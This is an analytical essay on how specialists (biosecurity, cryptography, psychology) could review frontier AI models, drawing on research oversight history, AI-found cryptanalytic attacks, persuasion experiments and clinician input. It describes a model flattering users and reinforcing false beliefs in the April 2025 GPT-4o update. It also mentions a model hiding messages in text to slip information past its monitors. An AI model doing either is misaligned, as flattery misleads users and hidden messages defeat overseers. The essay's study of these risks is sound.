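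There is a good argument for starting review only when someone plans to make an AI-generated design in a laboratory. As the Congressional Research Service points out, someone has to synthesise and test a design before anyone knows whether it works. Many designs will fail, and a committee that reviewed every one would spend most of its time on harmless failures. The government has also added a check at the synthesis stage. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who verify both the customer and the ordered sequence. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the companies that build the AI models.

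This arrangement relies on the later check to catch what the earlier one let through. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that will write the screening standards, has warned that current tools could miss some dangerous sequences designed by AI. Most of these rules also don't apply to privately funded laboratories, although the government encourages those laboratories to follow them and has a working group looking at private research. Norman and Bailey have proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research of concern account for the risks from AI, according to *Our Picks*, Homeland Security Newswire's digest of biosecurity articles.

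The argument for exempting purely computational work from review is weaker outside biology. A virus design has to pass through a supplier and a laboratory, which gives people two more chances to stop it. A working attack on a cipher is already a computer program, and a scam message only has to reach its victim. In cryptography and psychology, the exemption would cover most of what a reviewer ought to see.

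### Boards that protect the people in a study

NIH names three committees as the pillars of institutional oversight in biomedical research. One handles laboratory safety, another the care of animals, and the third, the Institutional Review Board, protects human participants. An Institutional Review Board has a different job from an IRE, despite the similar name, but it might seem the natural place to ask about misuse because it reviews research in psychology and other fields as well as medicine.

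Institutional review boards usually can't consider how a study's findings might later affect society, and Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain why in *ESR* (2021). The boards grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal rules turned these principles into requirements for research on human subjects. Under the same rules, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" from a study as part of the risk.

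When researchers test which messages written by a language model change volunteers' minds, a review board will ask whether the volunteers consented, whether the messages might distress them and who will see their answers. Under the federal rules, the board should not consider the chance that a scammer will use the most effective messages. If the researchers instead train a model on published sales letters, without volunteers, the board may decline to review the project because the research subject is an algorithm.

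The exclusion is partly sensible. A board can weigh a volunteer's risk against the value of a study and ask the volunteer to accept that risk, but it can't ask society for consent. If members could reject a study because of how its findings might one day be used, they could also block work they merely found distasteful. But the rule leaves a gap in psychology, where researchers are used to ethics review and may assume that an approved study has passed every test that matters.

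Another possible reason to keep the jobs separate is that reviews of misuse need more secrecy. NIH requires laboratory-safety committees to post their meeting minutes on a public website, which lets neighbours see how a laboratory handles accidents. Minutes that explained how to misuse an experiment would be an information hazard. The July 2026 policy allows IRE members to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the federal review body will publish a yearly report that leaves out sensitive details. An AI developer could likewise publish much more about how it protects the participants in its studies than about how a model could help a criminal.

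### Stanford's review of AI research

Bernstein and colleagues designed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to fill this gap at Stanford University. They wanted a process that nobody could skip and that began before researchers submitted a paper. They first considered other ways of getting AI researchers to think about harm, but checklists and drop-in advice reach only people who choose to use them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has required authors to include ethics content in their papers, but the requirement takes effect at submission, when researchers have already chosen their data, models and measures of success.

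One of Stanford's large AI funding programmes makes a short risk statement part of the grant application. Researchers describe their project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how the project's design reflects those principles. In one example, an AI system built to help students stay in education might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to leave. The team could respond by bringing in someone who studies marginalised learners and by testing whether the system works equally well across groups.

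The funding programme first judges the scientific merit of the applications and sends the ones it wants to support to the ESR. A panel of faculty members reads the statements, raises further risks, suggests collaborators and discusses changes with the researchers. The panel then makes its recommendation and the programme releases the money. In rare cases the panel might advise against funding a project, but the programme makes the final decision.

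The ESR handled 41 proposals in its first year. All the teams with large proposals and 29% of those with smaller "seed" proposals discussed their work with the panel at least once. Bernstein and colleagues analysed the reviews of 35 seed grants. If these were all the seed proposals, the panel went back to about 16 of the 41 teams and accepted the first statements of the other 25 or so, which is a manageable amount of work for professors with other jobs. Dual use was among the four most common concerns, along with harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people and gaps in the data.

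In surveys and interviews afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit to it again. These answers show that researchers will accept a compulsory review, which should encourage companies that worry their engineers would resist one. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because a researcher who added one paragraph and a researcher who abandoned a risky method could both report an influence. Bernstein and colleagues used interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme, which probably made it easier to complain, but people who have just received a grant still have reasons to be polite about the process. A stronger test would have independent readers compare the plans from before and after the review, without knowing which was which, and then check a year later what the teams had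 built.

The most recent panel drew on anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management science and engineering, medicine, philosophy, political science and sociology. With that range, it is well placed to notice that a project could harm someone. However, it has no members from psychology or economics departments, and most computer scientists do not specialise in breaking ciphers. Such a panel could notice that a persuasive chatbot might help swindlers, but it would need someone outside the panel to judge how much the chatbot would help them.

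### Life-science categories applied to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis tried to apply life-science review directly to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. They rewrote for these systems the seven categories of experiment that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity named in 2007 as deserving special attention. The July 2026 policy uses a list very similar to the board's.

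An obvious objection to comparing the two fields is that dangerous pathogens usually exist in nature, whereas people make AI systems. Proponents reply that the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either, since biologists created them for research. This is a fair reply. Where a danger comes from matters less than whether a committee can recognise it in a particular project, and some categories of danger are easier to recognise than others.

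One of the original categories covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The version for AI lists disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, which a model can start or make more effective. In both fields, a reviewer can ask how much worse the harm becomes. A biologist can compare an altered virus with its parent strain, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that a digital system has no inherent harmfulness of the kind a toxin has. The harm depends on who uses the model and for what. The category therefore works for AI only if someone can measure how much the model helps a fraudster or hacker.

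Another category concerns experiments that disrupt immunity or make a vaccine less effective. In AI, the counterpart of immunity is the set of tools that protect people from false content, such as watermarks, fact-checking software and programs that detect machine-written text. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that language models have developed much faster than these defences. The comparison is useful because a specialist can run a bank's fraud filter on messages from an old model and a new one and count how many get through. But as written, the category compares the progress of two whole fields, so a committee reviewing one model can't tell whether that model is the reason the defences are behind. The biological original also exempts work with a medical or agricultural justification. The AI version has no equivalent exemption, which a security company would need if it tried to defeat its own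 filter in order to improve it.

The analogy is weakest for the category that covers resistance to treatment and the ability to escape detection. In biology, the category applies when someone gives an agent a resistance it did not have. The version rewritten for AI lists unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, abilities that emerge without a reliable means of control, and models released without enough protection against copying. These are real problems, but unpredictability is different from resistance to a countermeasure, and nearly every large model is somewhat unpredictable. A closer match would be a change that lets a model keep a dangerous ability after its developer has tried to train it away.

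In biology, the seven categories pick out a small number of experiments, but the AI versions mostly describe language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that powerful generative AI research as a whole should count as DURC, which is no more useful to a committee choosing cases than Evans's view that all research is dual use. They also argue that applying the framework would have symbolic value because it would make politicians more aware of how AI is changing society, which may be true but does not help a reviewer choose between two checkpoints.

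Developers could again sort out which models need specialist review by turning each category into a comparison with the previous model. A reviewer might ask whether the new checkpoint gets more fraudulent messages past a particular filter, or whether it helps testers find flaws in a particular kind of software more often. Most models would pass most of these tests, and only the few that failed would need to go to a specialist.

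### What a private developer lacks

The life-science system and the ESR are both enforced through outside funding. A university that ignores the July 2026 policy can lose federal funds, and a Stanford researcher who ignores the ESR doesn't get the grant. A private AI developer has its own revenue and investors, and often pays its reviewers as well, but its managers can withhold resources from their own teams. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make new staff positions conditional on review. Computing time would be a stronger incentive, since nobody can train a large model without it. There is some precedent for review inside a company, because Microsoft Research has had an ethics programme since 2013 that looks at effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. But managers who withhold resources can also release them, and they want the model finished.

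An AI developer also has no fixed proposal for reviewers to assess. An institutional review entity reads a plan that names the agent, the method and the people involved, and the researcher has to report changes to the aims or key staff. The plan for a training run can specify the data, model size and cost, but not all the abilities that will emerge, and it does not identify the model's users. The Congressional Research Service notes a September 2026 report by the AI developer Anthropic about people who had got around its models' biosecurity safeguards. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. A university committee would have known who they were and what they were trying to do before they began.

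The rule for unexpected results is easier for AI developers to adopt because nobody has to predict the result. A virologist whose experiment may have become dangerous has to stop and notify others within 24 hours. Similarly, a developer could agree with specialists on a set of test results, then pause the run and bring in a specialist if a checkpoint produced any of them. Agreeing on those results before anyone has a reason to dispute them matters more than the exact deadline.

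The pathogen is the hardest part of biological review to replace when reviewing AI models. The July 2026 policy has no list of agents, but it still applies to research with a biological agent, and reviewers can look up how that agent spreads, whom it kills and which drugs work against it. Reviewers of a general-purpose model have no such starting point, so they have to decide for themselves what it might threaten and how to measure the threat. This is easier in cryptography, where a reviewer can name the cipher at risk and find out which systems rely on it, than in psychology, where the target may be one person's trust in a friend.

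## Cryptography: review of papers and review of models

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep data secret or prove who sent it. Cryptanalysis is the attempt to break those methods. Many researchers do both, because they come to trust a cipher when attempts to break it fail. The field has tried prior review once already, in the early 1980s, when American cryptographers could send their papers to an intelligence agency before publication under a voluntary scheme that some of them had helped to design.

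### The dispute with the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. When university researchers made major advances in cryptography in the late 1970s, officials worried that publication might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in the ones they had, or learn how to attack American codes.

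*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) describes how the conflict developed. In 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers by letter that presenting papers due at one of its symposia might expose the institute and the authors to prosecution under arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The institute went ahead, although some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give them legal backing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

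The next intervention was an official order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. The university applied for a patent in October 1977, and six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

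In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that two grant proposals would probably lead to results too dangerous to publish. The foundation funded both. It required one of the researchers, Leonard Adleman, to give officials up to 60 days to review any results that might need classification before he published them. The other researcher was Ronald Rivest, whose employer, MIT, objected to the wording of this requirement and negotiated a change.

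Inman said publicly that the government had too little control over private cryptography. But by 1980, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories, the Justice Department had concluded that applying export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA therefore needed researchers to cooperate.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA, which would also have defined what counted as cryptography. They rejected this partly because they had no security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. Instead,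 they recommended a trial on these terms:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal.
- It would return them promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted "to the extent feasible".
- An author who disagreed could ask a committee of five for a review. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the President's science adviser the other three.
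- Authors and publishers could ignore the advice or decline to take part.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government controls.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw a risk to national security in two of them, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the outcome. This record is encouraging, but the scheme was at most two years old, and authors had the most reason not to submit the papers the NSA was likely to object to. The NSA, too, worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through, and it disliked having security review run at the same time as a journal's own review.

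The NSA also had an interest in the outcome because weak ciphers abroad made its work easier. American businesses, however, needed strong ciphers to prevent fraud and sabotage. If the agency asked for a delay and could not fully explain why, an author could not tell which interest the delay served. The appeals committee offered limited reassurance because government officials appointed all five members, so authors were protected mainly by their right to ignore the advice.

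The right to ignore a reviewer's advice has a different effect when an AI company commissions a review of its own model. The company has an interest in release and may be too eager to proceed, so the public loses protection if the company can ignore the advice. Voluntary review makes sense when the reviewer may be too eager to impose restrictions, but much less sense in this case.

Wallerstein gives other reasons to be cautious about copying the scheme. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency understood the subject thoroughly, and problem papers were rare. AI developers can find reviewers who understand cryptography, but one model can produce more claimed results in a week than those reviewers can check in a month.

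### What a cryptographer would look for in a model

A cryptographer who reviews a model would look for at least three abilities, which call for different responses.

| What the model can do | Possible harm | How to verify it | Whom to tell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness in the mathematics of a scheme | Attackers read or forge messages in every product that uses the scheme | Run the attack against new keys or, if it is too slow to run, have specialists check the reasoning | The scheme's designers and the standards body, plus government agencies if the scheme is in use |
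| Find a flaw in software that implements a scheme | Attackers break the products that contain that code | Run the attack on the faulty code, then on a corrected version | The people who maintain the code |
| Hide messages in ordinary text | Criminals communicate, or an employee smuggles out data, without monitors noticing | Test whether the recipient can recover the message while trained detectors do no better than chance | The developer's security staff and the people who run the monitoring |

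A weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption standard is harder to deal with than faulty software, which maintainers can often correct with an update. Manufacturers build these standards into hardware that takes years to replace, and messages that an attacker recorded in the past may become readable.

Working attacks are unusually easy to verify. In a standard test, one program holds a secret key and answers only permitted questions, and the attack program has to recover the key or forge a message. Some tests instead ask the attack program to choose between two possibilities, which guessing would get right half the time. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) ran each test of that kind 20 times and required at least 17 wins, which random guessing would achieve about once in 1,000 attempts.

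Many attacks in the research literature would take far too long to test by running them. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof that such an attack works, but someone still has to confirm that the proof is about the right claim. Cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) describes verification as the new bottleneck, since models are better at producing plausible results than real ones.

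Claims about hidden messages need a different kind of care, because a message that a casual reader misses may be obvious to a detector that knows the technique. Cryptographers normally assume that an opponent knows the method and lacks only the key, so they would set a harder test than most evaluators would. The ability to hide messages also matters to the developer, because a model could use it to get information past the staff who monitor its output.

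### What models have found so far

Fluri and colleagues built their benchmark from 191 schemes, most of them candidates in competitions held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards. Models received the source code and normally had two hours to write a working attack. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Of these 49, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine; both models date from autumn 2025. Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 in 2026, and 47 when given sixteen hours.

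Some of those successes may come from memory, since the attacks were public. As a control, the researchers included AIMer, a scheme for which the efficient attack was published only in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. Some models recovered the secret when they had much more data than the published attack needs, but none worked out that attack's central method.

The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack, apart from four with attacks too slow for the main test. The five main models together broke 14 of the 142 at full strength, but ten of these breaks exploited programming errors and two exploited gaps in the written specification. The other two exploited real design flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. Mythos 5 exposed an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme, and Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the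 same way to recover the secret key of the SpoC scheme. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models, although the automatic tests leave little room for lenient grading.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, reports two larger results from Claude Mythos Preview, each of which cost about $100,000 in computing:

- HAWK was a candidate for a standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours the model found an attack that cut the expected cost of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.
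- AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, between 200 and 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice.

Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Green considered the HAWK result much more important than the other one. He also noted that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

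Models have since produced new mathematics too. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP differs from VNP, which researchers regard as a step towards resolving whether P equals NP. These proofs do not break a cipher, but AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warns that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key, depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Green similarly argues that public-key schemes rely on a handful of neatly structured problems that too few people have studied, whereas ciphers like AES are deliberately messy and hard to untangle. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with public-key schemes.

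### A faster attack from a checkpoint

Suppose a developer tests a model checkpoint and it produces ten pages of mathematics about a signature scheme that banks use. The pages describe a purported attack that would reduce the number of operations needed to forge a signature from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁹⁰. There is no working program, because even the improved attack would take too long to run.

A general evaluator could easily overreact to the claim because the attack supposedly cuts the computation required by a factor of 275 billion, or dismiss it because nobody can demonstrate the attack. A cryptographer would ask whether the attack works on the full scheme, what the attacker needs to have already, and whether it applies to the key sizes that banks use. If it passes those checks, she can work out how long it would take. A network of computers performing 2⁶⁰ operations a second would need about 9 trillion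 years for the old attack and 34 years for the new one. Customers would be safe this week, but the scheme would no longer be suitable for protecting anything for decades.

**Verification.** The developer limits access to the checkpoint and the ten pages while the cryptographer tests the attack on a smaller version of the scheme. If the computation required falls as the mathematics predicts, the claim is more credible. She must choose the smaller version carefully, because shrinking a scheme can create weaknesses that the original doesn't have. Fluri and colleagues found eight or nine such misleading successes for each model. A second specialist then checks the reasoning independently, which could take a while. Mythos Preview discovered its AES attack in a week, but two researchers at Anthropic, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

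During that month the developer has to decide whether to keep training and whether staff may use the model. The cryptographer's preliminary view matters most in these decisions. If she thinks the claim is probably wrong, limiting access to the record may be enough. If she thinks it is probably right and the same approach could work on other schemes, the developer has reason to keep the checkpoint away from most staff and to delay training that would improve the model's mathematical ability.

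Anthropic privately told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in late July. That worked well for a scheme nobody used yet. If a similar attack affected a signature scheme that banks used, the banks could not replace it in a month and its designers could not do it for them, so the AI developer would also have to tell the standards body and the government.

In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and were withholding their methods. The NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

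The NSA is a natural recipient because of its expertise, but it still breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In the hypothetical case, a developer could tell NIST and the scheme's designers at the same time, so that no single agency could keep the weakness for its own use. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the developer might send the full method only to those who need it to repair the scheme.

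A cryptographer can tell whether longer keys would repair a scheme or whether its whole family is in doubt. HAWK's designers would have had to double its key size to restore security, which would have removed much of its speed advantage. The attack did not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising. Without a cryptographer's advice, a cautious developer might have told people to abandon both schemes.

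A specialist can also prevent a harmful overreaction. In late November 2026 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two standards designed to resist quantum computers, and said it was somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Members of a newly formed panel of outside specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the work and judged a practical attack to be very far off, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Experts advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because stopping would leave them with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break more easily.

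Replacing encryption is slow even when everyone agrees on it. The US government had planned to finish its move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035, and an executive order in 2026 brought the deadline forward to 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to move their own systems by mid-2027. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, according to the NSA, and switching to new encryption cannot protect those copies.

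The developer could wait to publish the attack until most banks have replaced the scheme, but another model may find it before then, especially if it combines known tools, as the HAWK attack did. A cryptographer can estimate how likely that is. Two models found the same SpoC attack, and two companies found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, which suggests that an unpublished attack may not stay secret.

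Withholding results can also reveal information. In October, Birch pointed out that cryptography was absent from a list of 376 mathematics papers by OpenAI. In late November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies had results that would break some current cryptography, although he did not know the details. According to Infobae, he later complained about headlines on X that exaggerated his words. In the hypothetical case, the developer could reduce such speculation by announcing early which scheme to replace and by when, and publishing the method later. The announcement would show attackers where to look, so the cryptographer would have to judge how much it would help them.

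### Whether ordinary security testing would have caught it

Ordinary cybersecurity testing would probably have caught many of the software flaws. Security teams already use models to search code for mistakes, and ten of the 14 full-strength breaks in Fluri and colleagues' study were programming errors. Such testing is less suited to finding weaknesses in the mathematics. Many tests that involve cryptography are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the organisers plant a weakness and the model has to exploit it. A good score shows that the model can find the kinds of flaws the organisers thought of.

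A developer could add a benchmark like CryptanalysisBench, which can be run without a specialist and would flag any new attack that works within the time limit. It would miss the attack on the banks' signature scheme, because an attack that needs 2⁹⁰ operations never finishes. To catch it, someone would have to read the ten pages and recognise their importance.

Anthropic's experience is a reason not to overstate the need for specialists in discovery. The person who guided the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. In the AES work, early runs ended with firm statements from Claude that it could not improve on existing attacks, and a researcher got further mainly by telling it to keep trying. A cryptographer might have been more inclined to accept the model's first answer, since most of the field would have agreed with it. Anthropic did consult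 academics to confirm the findings. Specialists seem to add most after a model has produced a result, when a developer has to decide whether it is real and how urgently to act.

Cryptographers can review a model only if they can test it. Safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked Fluri and colleagues from evaluating either model, and they could test Mythos 5 only because they were working with Anthropic researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic are now strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This is reasonable, but it means that outside cryptographers will need special access to a less restricted version, which the developer will have to protect from theft.

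## Psychology and economics: harms that appear in people and markets

Much of the harm that psychologists and economists study doesn't show up in any single output, so they can rarely settle an argument by running a test, as cryptographers often can by running an attack. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him, and it replies that he should trust his instincts. If he gets that reply every night for a month, he may become more certain and more isolated, even though a reviewer would probably pass any one of the transcripts. Similarly, nobody can tell from one price whether a shop's pricing software is competing with the shop next door or has learned not to.

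The people affected may not complain either, so a developer that waits for complaints will learn about these harms late, if at all. A user who enjoys flattery gives the answer a thumbs-up, and a shopper doesn't know what the price would otherwise have been.

### Four ways a conversation can do harm

Suppose a woman is thinking of putting her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a model for advice. If the model gives her accurate reasons to invest, which she can weigh herself, that is persuasion. Manipulation gets around her judgement, such as by inventing a deadline or playing on her fear of letting her friend down. Sycophancy is flattery or agreement meant to please. If she says the restaurant can't fail and the model calls her plan brilliant, it strengthens a belief that may be false. Emotional dependence would mean that she has stopped talking to her sister about money, and about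 much else, because she prefers the model's company.

A swindler would want a model that persuades and manipulates well, so a reviewer can ask the usual dual-use question of how much the model would help a malicious person. Sycophancy and dependence often involve no malicious person, and can arise because a developer trained a model on what users liked. They count as dual use only in the broader sense that includes negligence, and a clinician is better placed than a fraud investigator to recognise them.

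### Models against expert persuaders

Some of the strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared six models with several groups of people across four experiments and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or a model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

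To give the human debaters a fair chance, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research each, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models still changed people's minds more than any of the human groups did.

| Human persuaders | Number | The models' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
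| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. The debaters matched the AI models only when the researchers made the models write short messages at human speed.

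Speed matters because it lets a model make more factual claims. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell them apart, because their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Asking people therefore won't show a reviewer whether a model is persuading or deceiving them, so someone needs to check the claims independently.

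In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the model about 21p more.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading is more reassuring about political campaigns than about fraud, because voters have to stay persuaded until election day, but a fraud victim only until the bank transfer goes through.

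The experiments are limited evidence about misuse. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, the donations were tiny, and nobody was trying to cheat them. A psychologist reviewing a model would also want to know how it performs over several weeks with someone who is lonely or frightened, which is harder to study ethically.

The results rule out waiting to call in specialists until a model is as persuasive as a human expert, because models have already passed that point in text. Reviewers have to ask what the persuasion could accomplish and for whom. They also have to be careful about sharing their evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study, does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train a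 more persuasive model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy is an ordinary update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

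The problem arose in post-training, when the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

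Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Its safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the release process.

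Some of the "expert testers" who talk to each new model before launch reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers at OpenAI who knew its rules for how models should behave. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between a vague objection from staff and favourable results from users. It went with the user results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

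By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems with deception or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight in release decisions, and promised to tell users about small updates as well as large ones. It also said it was considering an extra trial phase for volunteers. It acknowledged that it had been slow to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

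The case is mixed evidence for specialist review. It shows that people who talk to a model can notice a problem that the metrics miss, but those who noticed this one were not psychologists. A psychologist could have helped turn their vague impression into a measurement, perhaps by writing a hundred conversations in which the user was mistaken, angry or about to do something rash, then counting how often the new and old versions encouraged the user. Managers would have found a count harder to dismiss than a feeling. But OpenAI already had relevant research and written rules that discouraged sycophancy, so part of the failure was that existing knowledge was not used in the decision.

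The case also shows that user approval is a weak safety test. If a model does harm by pleasing people, a larger A/B test will make the developer more confident, mistakenly, that the model is safe.

### What clinicians changed

OpenAI brought in specialists on a larger scale later that year. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the model. Some clinicians wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, while others analysed or rated models' answers. They also reviewed the definitions of good and bad behaviour that OpenAI used to train and measure the model. OpenAI released the resulting update in ChatGPT on 3 October 2025, according to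 its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

Clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers that the updated GPT-5 and earlier models gave in especially difficult conversations. The table also gives the results of OpenAI's automated tests comparing the updated GPT-5 with the previous version.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliant answers in automated tests, before and after |
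|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI also estimated that in real use, answers falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. The clinicians' figures are lower, but their comparison was with an older model and used harder conversations, so the two sets don't conflict. Both measure what the model wrote, not whether distressed users later felt better, sought help or spent more time with their families, which a clinician would most want to know.

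OpenAI reports that the clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of answers, and calls this fair agreement. How much better than chance that is depends on how many answers they rejected. If two clinicians each rejected half the answers at random, they would agree 50% of the time, well below the 74% in the middle of OpenAI's range. If each rejected only a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), only slightly below 74%. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad answers, so the rejection rate was probably closer to half than to a fifth.

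Clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so a developer should consult several clinicians and examine the ones they disagree on. Some disagreements will come from unclear definitions, which OpenAI can fix. Others, which testing won't settle, will reflect different views of good care, such as how soon to suggest professional help to someone who only wants to talk.

Most of this early work concerned individual answers or single conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI reported progress on risks that build up over time. Its system writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger, and the model can use them in a later conversation. For example, someone who asks an ordinary-sounding question about medicines may need a different answer if they spoke of suicide the previous day. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology,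 advised on when the system should write a summary and how long the model should keep using it.

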